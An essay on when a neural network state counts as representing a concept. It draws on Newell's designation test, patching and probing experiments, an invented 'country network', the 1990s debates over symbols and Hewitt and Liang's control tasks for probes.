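# When does a neural network state represent a concept? Newell's designation test, probing, causal tracing and the problem of counting too much

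## Newell's designation test and what it asks of a network

Neural networks, the programs behind today's language models and image recognisers, turn each input into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and pass them through many layers of arithmetic to produce an output. Researchers who study this arithmetic often conclude that a vector *represents* a concept, for example that a particular vector in a language model is the model's concept of France. People rely on such conclusions when they use vectors to steer a model's answers or monitor it for trouble, and both uses are based on a mistake if the vector represents something else.

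It is not obvious what would make the claim about France true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a loose usage in machine learning in which any intermediate pattern of activity counts as a representation, so the word adds little. The paper adopts a narrower usage, in which a representation has content. This usage requires an account of what makes a vector represent cats, and not dogs or cat-shaped things. Its content might depend on its relation to the inputs or to the outputs.

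A few terms make the question easier to handle. A *state* is a measurable pattern of activity inside a network while the network processes an input. The word is deliberately neutral. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review of how several sciences talk about representation, use "internal state" in the same way, for something that may or may not qualify as a representation. In a transformer, the design on which most current language models rest, the most familiar states are the vectors of the *residual stream*. Every position in the text (roughly, every word) has such a vector, and each layer adds to it:

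new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention part mainly brings in information from other positions. The MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, which is a small network) transforms the information already at the position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, describes the stream as a communication channel that all the components share.

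The *source* is what a state supposedly stands for, in this case the country that a prompt names. To connect a state with a source, researchers may train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the source from the state. If it predicts well, the state contains information about the source. They may also use *patching*, in which they run the network on two prompts, replace a state in one run with the same state from the other, and check whether the output changes.

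Suppose a probe recovers "France" from a vector nearly every time, and patching in the corresponding vector from a prompt about Italy changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". Many researchers would say that the vector represents the country. Whether they are right depends on what it means for one thing to stand for another, which no amount of probing and patching can define. Fifty years ago, the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed a definition based on what behaviour depends on.

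### The definitions of 1976 and 1980

Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, received the Turing Award in 1975 and used their lecture in part to explain what a symbol is. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) describes a kind of machine called a physical symbol system. It holds physical patterns (symbols), joins them into larger structures (expressions), and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Nothing in this description makes a symbol *about* anything. Earlier theory had no explicit notion of aboutness either, and treated the zeros and ones on a Turing machine's tape as inert.

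Newell and Simon date the change to 1956, when list processing arrived. In this style of programming, a list can hold the address of another list. Colleagues would ask them where the data were, meaning which list held the actual bits of the content. There was no such list, only symbols that pointed to other structures.

Newell and Simon's definition grew out of that practice. They say an expression designates an object if a machine that has the expression "can either affect the object itself or behave in ways dependent on the object". In both cases the machine has gained "access to the object via the expression", which they call the essence of designation.

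Newell restated the idea four years later in *Physical symbol systems* (1980). "An entity X designates an entity Y relative to a process P," he wrote, "if, when P takes X as input, its behavior depends on Y." Augusto (2021), in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*, quotes this sentence alongside the one from 1976. Dahlbäck also quotes it in *A Symbol Is Not A Symbol*, and reports that Newell regarded designation as more or less synonymous with reference, denotation, meaning and standing for. Newell also used "representation" as another term for a structure that designates, so his definition of designation is also a test for representation. The 1980 wording drops the clause about affecting the object and adds the process P. A claim that a network state designates something must therefore specify the state X, the thing Y that it designates, and the process P that takes X as input.

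X is the thing that stands for something else. It is an expression in Newell and Simon's machines and a state in a network.

Y is the thing X stands for. According to an editor's note in a later reprint of Newell and Simon, their sense of designation covers only relations inside a computer. But Newell in 1980 let Y be any entity, "whether in the external world or in the memory", as Augusto quotes him. If the French government moved the capital to Lyon tomorrow, a language model trained last year would still answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, because its answer depends on which country the prompt names and not on the current state of France. The usual experiments change the prompt, not the world, so the Y they test is a fact about the prompt.

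*The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1981) explains why a definition of representation needs P, the process that takes X as input. Newell calls a data structure by itself "impotent". It represents something because all the procedures that process it transform it in ways that fit interpreting it as representing that thing. For example, the eight bits 01000001 represent the number 65 to a routine that adds and the letter A to a routine that displays text, so the bits alone don't determine what they represent.

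For a network, the natural choice of P is a later part that takes the state as input, and what the state designates may depend on which part is chosen. A probe is also a process that takes the state as input. If its prediction depends on the country named in the prompt, then the state designates that country relative to the probe, even if no part of the network uses the state. The claim "this vector represents France" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the process.

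### Access and tracking

To find out whether behaviour depends on Y, an experimenter changes Y and observes the behaviour. The phrase "depends on Y" does not specify whether X may change along with Y, and how the definition applies to networks depends on the answer.

Suppose a program prints capital cities from records stored at numbered addresses, and the record for Italy, at address 40, contains "Rome". When the program receives the number 40, a *pointer* to the record, it goes to that address and prints the capital it finds there. If someone changes the entry to "Turin", the program still receives 40 but prints "Turin". This illustrates the *access reading* of designation, in which a change in Y (the record) changes what the process does even when X (the pointer) is held fixed.

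Suppose, by contrast, that the light sensor on a street lamp gives 3 volts in daylight and 0.2 volts at night, and a controller turns the lamp on whenever the voltage falls below 1 volt. The lamp's behaviour depends on the light, but only through the voltage. If an engineer clamps the wire at 3 volts, the lamp stays off even at night, because the light (Y) makes no difference once the voltage (X) is held fixed. The voltage therefore designates the light only on the *tracking reading*, on which X varies with Y and what happens downstream varies with X.

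To write the difference down, let x and y be the values of X and Y, and b the behaviour of P.

- Pointer: b = P(x, y), and x does not depend on y.
- Sensor: x = f(y), and b = P(x).

The access reading requires some fixed x for which P(x, y) and P(x, y′) differ. The sensor fails this test because its P depends on y only through x. The tracking reading requires that f give different values of x for different values of y, and that P respond differently to different values of x. The pointer fails because editing the record leaves the number 40 unchanged. The access reading is stricter, but something can pass it and still fail the tracking reading.

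The access reading also needs Newell and Simon's phrase "via the expression". Suppose a faulty program ignores its input and always prints the capital from record 40. For any fixed input, its behaviour depends on that record, but the input plays no part in the dependence. In real access, the value of X determines which Y affects the output. If the input is 40, the output depends on record 40 and not on record 41, and changing the input to 41 reverses this.

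Newell's text supports both the access reading and the tracking reading. Taken literally, the 1980 sentence favours access, because P takes X as input, so X is given, and the behaviour then depends on Y. But Newell's explanation of how a symbol system designates things in general looks much more like tracking. In the passage that Augusto reproduces, a system creates an expression that is "dependent on the entity in some way". Later, a process takes the expression as input and acts on what the expression records, so its behaviour depends on the entity. Here X varied with Y when the system made it, and the later process has only X as information about Y. Anyone who cites Newell for a claim about a network should say which reading they mean.

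Most experiments on networks vary X, the state. Patching overwrites the state to show how the later layers respond to different values, which tests the downstream half of the tracking reading. Comparing the state across prompts, with or without a probe, tests the upstream half, that the state varies with the source. Neither procedure holds the state fixed while the source changes. That experiment would be strange for a typical state, because anything that reaches the later layers through the state is already in its value, as with the voltage on the sensor's wire.

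### A transformer that looks up variables

A network state can give access to the thing it designates when that thing is elsewhere in the network or in the same input, and the state helps to fetch it. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on a task of this kind. The task is the same as the pointer program's, but the network had no built-in addressable memory.

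Each input is a program of 17 lines. The first 16 set a letter equal to a digit, as in k=2, or to another letter, as in j=k. The last line queries a letter, and the network has to output the digit that letter leads to. With the lines k=2, j=k and w=j, a query about w leads to j, then to k, then to 2, which is a chain of three steps. The chains ranged from one step to four, and every program also contained irrelevant chains, some of which branched off from the relevant one. The network had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters. It trained on 450,000 programs and correctly answered more than 99.9% of test programs outside that set.

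The network's accuracy is already some evidence for access. If k=2 is changed to k=7 while the query and all the links stay the same, the right answer changes from 2 to 7. If the query is instead a letter on an unrelated chain, the right answer doesn't depend on k. A network that gets nearly all such programs right therefore behaves like the pointer program over this range of inputs, because the letter in the query determines which digit matters.

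Wu and colleagues then looked for the route the digit takes through the network. They made pairs of programs that differed only in the digit at the root of the relevant chain. They patched residual-stream vectors from one run into the other, one position and one layer at a time, and recorded which patches made the network output the new digit. In most programs, the patches that worked were at positions along the chain, on the right-hand sides of its assignments, and then at the queried letter and the colon after it. Patching single attention heads, the units that carry information between positions, gave matching results. Two heads in layers 6 and 7 handled the first step of a chain, three heads in layers 7 to 9 handled the second and third, and three in layer 11 moved the digit to the output position.

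A further experiment separated names from values. Wu and colleagues used linear classifiers to identify 10 vector components that predict the digit on a line and 26 that predict the letter. They then swapped only one set of components between runs. The swap had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases for digits and 87.08% for letters. They conclude that the network uses its residual stream as an addressable memory, which seems a fair description on this evidence.

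This is still not a textbook pointer. The vectors that the researchers patched carry the digit itself along the chain, and they relate to it as the voltage relates to the light. They pass Newell's test by tracking the digit. The letter, rather than the vectors, has something like access to a digit that the program gives elsewhere.

The network also learned a shortcut. In an early phase of training, up to about step 14,000, it scored 56% largely by picking the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, where the roots of long chains tend to be. Its output on many programs then depended on the first line's digit when the query was held fixed, but this dependence did not run through the query, much as in the faulty program that always prints record 40. The finished network still uses the shortcut when the answer is on the first line and the chain has two or more steps. In those cases,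 the digit goes directly to the final colon at layer 1. Patches at that colon, at layer 2, succeeded more than 80% of the time throughout training. For those programs, the patching results give little sign that the network uses the intermediate letters.

### The country network

The experiment with variables is unusual, since most claims about states in networks concern tracking. A small invented network, the *country network*, is enough to show what the tracking reading tests. Nobody has trained it, and we stipulate what each part does.

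Its prompts ask for the capital or the language of France, Italy, Spain or Japan. A few prompts name no country, such as "What is the capital of music?" The source is the country that the prompt names, with "none" as a fifth possibility. The output is a word together with a probability, which expresses the network's confidence in the word. Between prompt and output there are five states:

- A holds the country: France, Italy, Spain, Japan or nothing.
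- D is an exact copy of A, and no later part of the network takes it as input.
- G is 1 if the prompt names any country and 0 if it names none.
- S is the number of letters in the country's name, which is 6 for France and 5 for each of the others.
- K holds the capital, which the network computes from A.

The last stage of the network also receives the type of question, and it follows fixed rules. If G is 0, the output is "unknown". If G is 1 and the question is about a capital, the output is the word in K. If G is 1 and the question is about a language, the last stage computes the language from A without using K. S affects only the probability of the output, which is 0.80 if S is 6 and 0.90 if S is 5. For "What is the capital of France?" the network therefore has A = France, D = France, G = 1, S = 6 and K = Paris, and it outputs "Paris" with probability 0.80.

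The tracking reading yields a simple test for such states, the *dependence test*. A state passes if it meets two conditions:

1. The state varies with the source: at least two prompts that differ in the source give it different values.
2. Changing the state changes the output: on at least one prompt, some replacement value for the state leads to a different output, while everything that does not depend on the state stays as it was.

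All five states meet the first condition, since each takes more than one value as the country changes. To test the second condition, we run the network on the prompt about the capital of France and patch in one state at a time. Each replacement comes from the prompt about the capital of Italy, except G's, which comes from the prompt about music.

| State | Value before | Value after the patch | Output after the patch | Dependence test |
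|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | France | Italy | "Rome", 0.80 | passes |
| D | France | Italy | "Paris", 0.80 | fails |
| G | 1 | 0 | "unknown" | passes |
| S | 6 | 5 | "Paris", 0.90 | passes |
| K | Paris | Rome | "Rome", 0.80 | passes |

Patching A changes the answer through K, which the network recomputes from the new value. Patching S counts because the output includes the probability. A researcher who recorded only the word would see no effect and would conclude that S fails the test, so the result depends partly on what the researcher treats as behaviour.

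None of the five states in the country network passes the access reading, because none of them is used to look anything up. If we hold A at France and change the prompt from the language of France to the language of Japan, the network still answers "French". The probability rises from 0.80 to 0.90, but that change comes through S, not A.

The dependence test is close to the field's working standard. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a network's activation space, such as a direction, whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence or expression of a concept. Their simplest example is a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue" and nearly inactive otherwise, and that shifts the output towards or away from blue things when researchers manipulate it. The definition is closer to the dependence test than this example is, since the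 example also requires the neuron to be active for almost nothing but blue and its effect on the output to concern blue. They also warn that a structure that passes may be only one of several that a network uses for the same concept. For example, a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request may be only part of how the model represents refusal.

D is the state on which probing and the dependence test disagree. A probe would recover the country from D as well as from A, because the two hold the same values. Baker and colleagues describe the general case, in which a state contains task-relevant information in an easily decoded format but the system doesn't use it. They say researchers differ on whether such a state is a representation. D represents the country for those who count any state that carries information, but not for those who require the system to use the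 state. Newell's definition also requires use, but use by a process P that someone must first specify. D designates the country relative to a researcher's probe, but designates nothing relative to the last stage of the network, which never takes D as input.

Inside the network, what K designates also depends on the process that uses it. When the question is about a capital, the last stage takes K as input and the answer depends on K. When the question is about a language, K still varies with the country, but changing K from Paris to Rome leaves the answer at "French". K therefore designates nothing relative to the process that answers language questions. It still passes the dependence test, because that test requires only that the state make a difference on some prompt.

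Even for questions about capitals, the test doesn't settle whether K stands for France or for Paris, because each country in the example has one capital and K varies with both in exactly the same way. G passes the test with the country as its source, although it has the same value for France and Japan. S also passes, although it has the same value for Italy, Spain and Japan and never changes the word the network gives. Because G and S pass, one could object that the test admits too much.

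## Why dependence on a source admits too many states

If passing the dependence test is enough for a state to represent the country, then G and S both represent it, and so do many other states that nobody would call a network's concept of a country. This is the problem of *overinclusion*, in which a test counts states as representations of a concept when it shouldn't.

### The argument from overinclusion

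The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If dependence is all that representation takes, every state that passes the dependence test for a source represents that source.
2. Many states in a network pass the test for the country, including G and S in the country network.
3. G and S do not represent the country.
4. Therefore, representation takes more than dependence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks dependence is enough has to reject one of them.

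A defender who adopts the access reading of "dependence" can exclude the unwanted states G and S, but only by also excluding A, the best candidate in the network for a representation of the country.

A defender might also say that G instead represents whether the prompt names a country. That is surely the better description of G, but the dependence test gives no reason to prefer it. Changing the prompt from "the capital of France" to "the capital of music" changes both which country the prompt names and whether it names one, so G passes the test with either as its source. Choosing the better source would require a rule from outside the test, and representation would then require more than dependence.

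It is a judgement that G and S do not represent the country, but there are reasons for it. G has the same value for France and Japan, so no later part of the network could use G alone to treat them differently. S separates France from the other three countries, but it depends on the spelling of the name. If someone extended the network to Burma, which is also called Myanmar, S would be 5 under one name and 7 under the other. One could reply that G represents the country coarsely, as the word "bird" describes a robin coarsely. In that sense "G represents the country" is true, but most people who hear it would wrongly expect G to differ between countries.

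### Which states pass

G and S exist because we stipulated them. Real networks have states like them too, and some of these are unavoidable.

Every state in the chain from the source to the output can pass. The country network computes K from A and the answer from K, and both A and K pass. In a deep network, such a chain may have dozens of states, from the input vector for the word "France" to the list of probabilities from which the network takes its answer. The vector and the probabilities both vary with the country, and changing either changes the output.

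But the states in a chain need not all stand for the same thing. Suppose an engineer alters the step that computes K so that France yields "Lyon". A still holds France, and the network still gives French as the language, but K now holds Lyon, so K follows the capital rather than the country.

G is an *enabling condition*. The network gives an answer only if G is 1, but G doesn't affect which answer it gives. The computer's power supply is also an enabling condition, but it fails the test because it is the same for every prompt. G passes only because a few prompts name no country. A researcher who used only prompts about the four countries would find that G is always 1 and reject it. Adding the prompt about music would make G pass, even though the network is unchanged.

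S is an incidental factor because it affects the network's confidence in the answer but not the answer itself. Most real transformers contain a state like this. Before each attention or MLP step, they rescale the residual-stream vector to a standard size by dividing it by a number that depends on the whole vector. This number will normally differ slightly between a prompt about France and one about Italy, and overwriting it will normally shift the output probabilities slightly. It therefore passes the test with the country as its source, and it would pass with the prompt's length or punctuation as its source for the same reason.

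Whole layers pass for a reason that has nothing to do with how they store the country. Let x be a prompt, and let h = f(x) be the complete state of a layer that everything must go through on its way to the output. Let F(h) be the output. Suppose the network gives different outputs for a prompt about France, x₁, and a prompt about Italy, x₂:

F(f(x₁)) ≠ F(f(x₂))

Then f(x₁) and f(x₂) must differ, because otherwise F would give the same output for both. The layer therefore varies with the country. Patching f(x₂) into the run on x₁ changes the output from F(f(x₁)) to F(f(x₂)), so both conditions of the dependence test hold.

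The proof assumes only that the network's outputs differ and that the layer is the only route to them. In a transformer, the complete state of a layer consists of the residual-stream vectors at all positions. A model with 80 layers therefore has at least 80 states that pass the test for any source that its output depends on.

The same thing happens with smaller groups of states. If a state passes, so does any larger state that contains it, because an experimenter can change the part that matters and let the rest take whatever values follow. The five states of the country network form 31 combinations, counting single states. Only D by itself fails. The other 30 pass, including A and D together, although D does nothing.

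### Robots, a penguin and a driving network

The remaining reply is to accept that all these states are representations. Vera and Simon (1993) came close to this in *Situated Action*. Simon had co-written, with Newell, the lecture that first defined designation. He and Vera were defending the idea that intelligence depends on symbols against a movement called situated action. Many in that movement held that people and robots mostly respond directly to their surroundings, without symbols or internal models.

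Vera and Simon count a pattern as a symbol if it can designate something, and they explain designation as access to an object, much as Newell and Simon had. This suggests the access reading, but many of their examples fit only the tracking reading.

Vera and Simon took some of their examples from their opponents. One of these, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had built mobile robots called Creatures that wandered around an office without any central model of it. In the lowest layer of control, sonar sensors produced a map of the surroundings every second. One module stopped the robot if an object lay directly ahead. Another added the sonar readings into a single repulsive force and checked it against a threshold, and a third turned the robot directly away from that force. Vera and Simon called the Creatures "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems" because they convert sensory information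 into symbols and process these into motor commands.

Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman, plays a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. It identifies objects by their current role, as in "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me", so the same expression may pick out different bees at different moments. Agre and Chapman argued that Pengi therefore doesn't use symbols in the traditional sense. Vera and Simon answered that the expression denotes the class of bees chasing the penguin. They added that by Agre and Chapman's logic, words such as "this" and "she" would not be symbols either. Their answer seems right, so a symbol need not be a permanent name for one thing.

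But Vera and Simon went much further, writing that DNA certainly represents its information symbolically. They also held that in a hard-wired link between a stimulus and a response, the incoming nerve impulse denotes whatever produced it and the outgoing signal denotes the action. Such an impulse passes the dependence test, but so would almost anything else on the path from stimulus to response.

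The case that caused the most trouble, a robot vehicle called Navlab, appears only in a footnote. Navlab had driven itself along a half-mile suburban course with three intersections. In one version, a neural network steered. It had learned by matching images from a camera facing the road with a human driver's actions. It followed roads well but could not decide to turn left to reach a destination, so a separate navigator made such decisions. Vera and Simon considered the whole vehicle a symbol system. They added that they believed the network was symbolic too, but they declined to discuss the question there.

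Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, a response to their article, objected that this usage puts vending machines in the same class as cats and people. "What then does 'symbol system' explain?" he asked. A vending machine qualifies because its running total depends on the coins inserted and determines whether the machine releases a drink. Clancey also argued that DNA is a symbol only for the scientist who studies it, since the organism does not interpret its own DNA as meaning anything. Likewise, a researcher can label a network state "France" without anything in the network treating that state as standing for France.

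Vera and Simon replied to Clancey that same year. According to Slezak (1994), in *Situated Cognition*, they denied that they had confused different notions of symbol, and they distinguished five categories. They said the central properties of symbols are being patterned and denoting. They also complained that their critics offered almost no empirical evidence, and advised them to "get out of the armchair".

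Dean Pomerleau had developed ALVINN, the network in the footnote. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, accused Vera and Simon of trying to force it "into their already bulging symbolist tent". Newell and Simon had hypothesised that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Touretzky and Pomerleau argued that if every signal is a symbol, this hypothesis claims only that intelligence can be digitised. Symbol systems would then be sufficient for intelligence because a general-purpose computer can simulate any process that can be digitised, and necessary because every intelligent animal has pathways that carry signals. The hypothesis would be true, but this could be established without studying intelligence.

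The same thing can happen to claims about networks. If every state in the chain from the prompt to the answer represents the country, then calling a state a representation of the country adds nothing to the claim that it is in that chain.

Vera and Simon's emphasis on denotation could answer this, because a signal that denotes nothing would not be a symbol. But then they need to explain which signals denote. Slezak thought they had much the better of the exchange with their critics on other matters, but he complained that "patterned and denoting" are hardly unproblematic properties. Philosophers had been failing to explain how a physical pattern comes to be about something outside itself. In their first article, Vera and Simon had said they could not give a full theory of denotation there, and they referred readers to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke. The omission matters because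 their argument depends on the word. When they say that a nerve impulse denotes its cause, only a theory of denotation could show that they mean more than that the cause produced the impulse.

Slezak also saw that more experiments could not have settled the matter. Both sides could agree on every fact about how the Creatures' modules work and still disagree about whether the signals between them are symbols.

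Anderson and Perlis (2002), in *Symbol Systems*, remark that on Newell's account almost anything can be a symbol. They accept Pengi's states as symbols because these denote things, if only by their role. They do not accept the states of Genghis, a six-legged robot that Brooks also built. Genghis records the position of each leg as two numbers, one horizontal and one vertical. One module continually adds up the six horizontal numbers and sends the sum to every leg, so that when one leg moves forward, all of them shift back a little to compensate. Anderson and Perlis see a direct causal link between the numbers and the legs, but no denotation and no systematic way to combine the numbers into larger structures.

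The sum varies with the position of each leg and affects how the robot moves, so it passes the dependence test six times, once with each leg as its source. But the sum alone cannot show which leg has moved.

Anderson and Perlis nonetheless say that there is "certainly representation here", because they think a state can represent something without being a symbol. Deciding that Genghis's numbers aren't symbols therefore doesn't settle which of them represent what. The dispute of the 1990s was about symbols, which most of these writers expect to be parts of larger structures. A vector in a neural network might represent France without being a symbol.

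### Ramsey on receptors

The philosopher William Ramsey raised a similar objection about representation itself. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he discusses the *receptor* notion, on which a state represents something because it responds reliably to that thing and has effects in the system. Scientists often rely on this notion when they say that a neuron that fires in response to an edge represents edges. Ramsey asks what such a state does that makes it a representation rather than some other component. A relay also responds reliably to one thing and causes another, he argues, and many devices contain relays that represent nothing.

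The wire in the street lamp does this job. An electrician can explain the whole device without saying that the voltage means night. Saying so may not be false, but it explains nothing more about the lamp.

The objection also applies to A, whereas the argument from overinclusion was meant to exclude only G and S. Like them, A responds reliably to the country and causes the answer, so the dependence test cannot distinguish it from a relay. Ramsey accepted this kind of consequence, concluding that many states that neuroscientists and builders of neural networks call representations do not work as representations. He allowed that others do, such as those that serve as parts of an internal model.

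Anyone who wants to count A as a representation but not the wire therefore has to find a difference between them. One proposal is that different values of A lead to correspondingly different answers. Another is that A has the function of indicating the country and can misrepresent it. The dependence test requires neither. Ramsey's objection refutes the view that dependence is enough for representation, but it doesn't settle whether A represents the country on some better account.

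### Information, usability and use

Many scientists use the word "representation" loosely and still get good results. Baker and colleagues explain how by sorting uses of the word into three levels. At Level 1, a representation is any state that carries information about something. At Level 2, the information must also be potentially usable, meaning it bears on the system's goals, is in a format that later parts could process, or both. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state, so that it has a causal effect on what happens downstream.

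Information can be useful without being easy to decode, and easy to decode without being useful. The signals leaving the eye contain information about which object a person is looking at, which is useful for many tasks, but the brain has to process them a good deal before a simple classifier could identify the object. Conversely, a rat searching a maze for food may have a state from which a classifier can easily recover the texture of the walls. The texture doesn't help the rat find food, though it would be useful if the rat wanted to climb out.

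Level 1 admits even more than the dependence test does. At this level, any state that varies with the input in a non-accidental way represents it, whether or not the system uses the state. A person's heart rate represents excitement, and green leaves represent past sunlight. Causes also represent their effects, so in the country network the word "France" in the prompt would represent A. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this but still defend the notion for some purposes.

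One purpose is to compare states without arguing about which ones count as representations. Machine-learning researchers ask, for example, whether a representation is *sufficient*, meaning that it contains all the information in the input that matters for the task, and *minimal*, meaning that it contains nothing else. For naming the capitals of the four countries, A and K are sufficient, while G and S are not, because neither separates Italy from Japan. A whole layer of a real model would probably be sufficient but not minimal, because it also carries information about things like punctuation. Researchers can use these comparisons to identify what is wrong with G, S and the layer even if all of them count as representations. Level 1 also gives experimenters a place to start, because they can measure whether a state varies with something in the world.

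Level 1 is less useful for determining what a particular state stands for. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. At Level 1, such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture, all at the same time. Level 1 also cannot distinguish correct representation from error. A person wearing glasses that flip the image will reach to the left for something on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

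Baker and colleagues say the levels support different research projects, and do not think the higher levels are more correct. They doubt that any single definition would satisfy everyone, even among themselves. This is a good defence of using "representation" loosely within a project that needs only information, but it doesn't cover a move from one level to another, which is easy to make without noticing. They give the example of a neuroscientist who shows that a cell's activity correlates with a stimulus and then calls the activity a representation. Readers often take this to mean that later brain regions use the information, which the correlation doesn't show.

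Requiring use still admits too many states. D fails at Level 3, but the last stage of the network uses both G and S, in the sense that both causally affect the output. If use means only this, both still count as representations of the country.

### When overinclusion does harm

For some jobs, a broad list of states is the right one. An engineer who wants to shrink the country network without changing its outputs needs to know which states affect those outputs. The engineer has to keep G and S but can remove D, whether or not G really represents the country.

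Admitting too many states matters more when someone builds a tool on the claim that a state represents France. Suppose one engineer wants a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a prompt is about France, and another wants an edit that makes the network treat questions about France as questions about Italy. For each of the five states, the table shows what happens when they try the monitor on prompts about all four countries and the edit on both types of question about France.

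| State | Alarm if | Result of the monitor | Edit | Capital after the edit | Language after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A = France | correct for all four | A set to Italy | "Rome" | "Italian" |
| D | D = France | correct for all four | D set to Italy | "Paris" | "French" |
| G | G = 1 | alarm for all four | G set to 0 | "unknown" | "unknown" |
| S | S = 6 | correct for all four | S set to 5 | "Paris" | "French" |
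| K | K = Paris | correct for all four | K set to Rome | "Rome" | "French" |

Only A works for both engineers, although A, G, S and K all pass the dependence test.

The monitor based on S is the most misleading because it makes no mistakes on the four countries, where only France has six letters. If the network's makers later add Sweden, which also has six letters, the monitor will raise a false alarm on every prompt about it, and the earlier results would have shown no sign of the problem.

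The monitor based on D works even though D fails the dependence test. A monitor needs only information, so Level 1 is the right standard for it, at least while D remains an accurate copy. If someone changes A to Italy after the network has made the copy, D will still be France, and the monitor will report France while the network gives answers about Italy.

Edits have a stricter requirement, because the network must use the edited state in the right way. An engineer who tests the edit of K only on questions about capitals will see "Rome" and wrongly conclude that the network now takes France for Italy. Questions about language would reveal the mistake. G poses a similar risk when an edit is meant to stop the network from answering questions about France. Setting G permanently to 0 makes the network output "unknown" for every prompt about France, but it also disrupts answers about Japan, which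 tests limited to France would miss.

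## Probing: is the information there?

An engineer who wants to monitor a network for prompts about France needs a state from which a classifier can identify them. Researchers look for such states by probing. They also treat a successful probe as evidence that a network represents a concept, and according to *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), many claims about networks rely on that evidence alone. A probe can show that a state contains information about a concept, but it is much harder to show that training put the information there or that the network uses it.

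### Training and testing a probe

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect inputs and label each one for the concept, for example with the country it names.
2. Run the network on every input and record the state, such as the vector at layer 12 for the last word.
3. Train a classifier on some of the inputs to predict the label from the state. The network itself does not change.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the other inputs, which are called *held-out* inputs.

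The simplest classifier is a *linear probe*. It multiplies the state h by a table of numbers W, adds a list of numbers b, and predicts the label with the highest score:

scores = Wh + b

Each row of W is one label's direction in the space of possible states. The label's score is higher the further the state extends in that direction.

The held-out inputs must differ enough from the training inputs. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) used probes to test whether the states of a vision-language model contain the spatial relation between a construction worker and an excavator. The 710 images formed 355 pairs, and both images in a pair always went on the same side of the split between training and held-out images, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a scene from its training.

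Suppose the country network's prompts name the four countries equally often, and a linear probe can separate the values of each state. We train one probe on each state with questions about capitals and test it with questions about languages.

| State | Accuracy on "Which country?" | Accuracy on "France or not?" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| D | 100% | 100% |
| K | 100% | 100% |
| S | 50% | 100% |
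| G | 25% | 75% |

G is 1 for all four countries, so a probe on G cannot tell them apart. It still scores 75% on the second question by always answering "not France", so a probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the score of a constant guess. A probe on S can identify France but cannot tell the other three countries apart.

On the first question, probing does better than the dependence test because it excludes both G and S. But it admits D, the copy that no later part of the network uses. It also can't distinguish A from K without prompts that break the usual pairing of country and capital. If the network also answered questions about the past, K would be Kyoto for a question about Japan's capital in 1800. A probe trained on present-day questions would then recover Japan from A but not from K.

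### Linear probes and more powerful ones

A linear probe can only find information that a weighted sum can extract. The attention heads and MLPs of a transformer also begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so whatever a linear probe finds is at least in a format those components could use.

The usual alternative is an MLP probe, which has one or more hidden layers. People who choose it assume that a network may store information in a more complicated format. Suppose a state contains two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the concept is present when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum with a threshold can pick out those cases, but a small MLP can. However, the MLP may succeed by comparing the two numbers itself, even if nothing in the network ever compares them.

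This problem gets worse as probes become more powerful. If a state preserves everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should report a probe's accuracy and complexity together, since a probing method that ignores the trade-off between them is easy to game.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model. Probes can recover parts of speech from its states very accurately. For comparison, they built a *control task* by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels. The label stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "ran" might be labelled an adjective in every sentence. A probe can learn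 such labels only by memorising them word by word.

They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are their results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

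The large MLP's 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same probe learned arbitrary labels almost as well. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and made the probe far more selective. Dropout did not reliably improve selectivity. It randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, and was then the most popular way to restrain probes.

A second task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. An MLP probe scored 92.3% on this task and 93.0% on its control. But MLPs were still more accurate than the simpler probe on the real task after Hewitt and Liang tuned both for selectivity. This suggests that some of ELMo's information about sentence structure is in a format that the simpler probe can't extract, so Hewitt and Liang did not conclude that everyone should use the simplest probe.

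Hewitt and Liang held that only the probe itself can learn a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this, because a state may also contain the information the control task requires. The paper's own probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's figures support the objection. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer and about 65% with its second, so the score depends on how easily the probe can identify the word from its state.

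The country network is an extreme case. If we give each of the four countries a random label, a linear probe on A learns those labels perfectly, so its selectivity is zero even though A is the best candidate in the network. A control task is informative only when many different items share a label, as thousands of words share 45 parts of speech.

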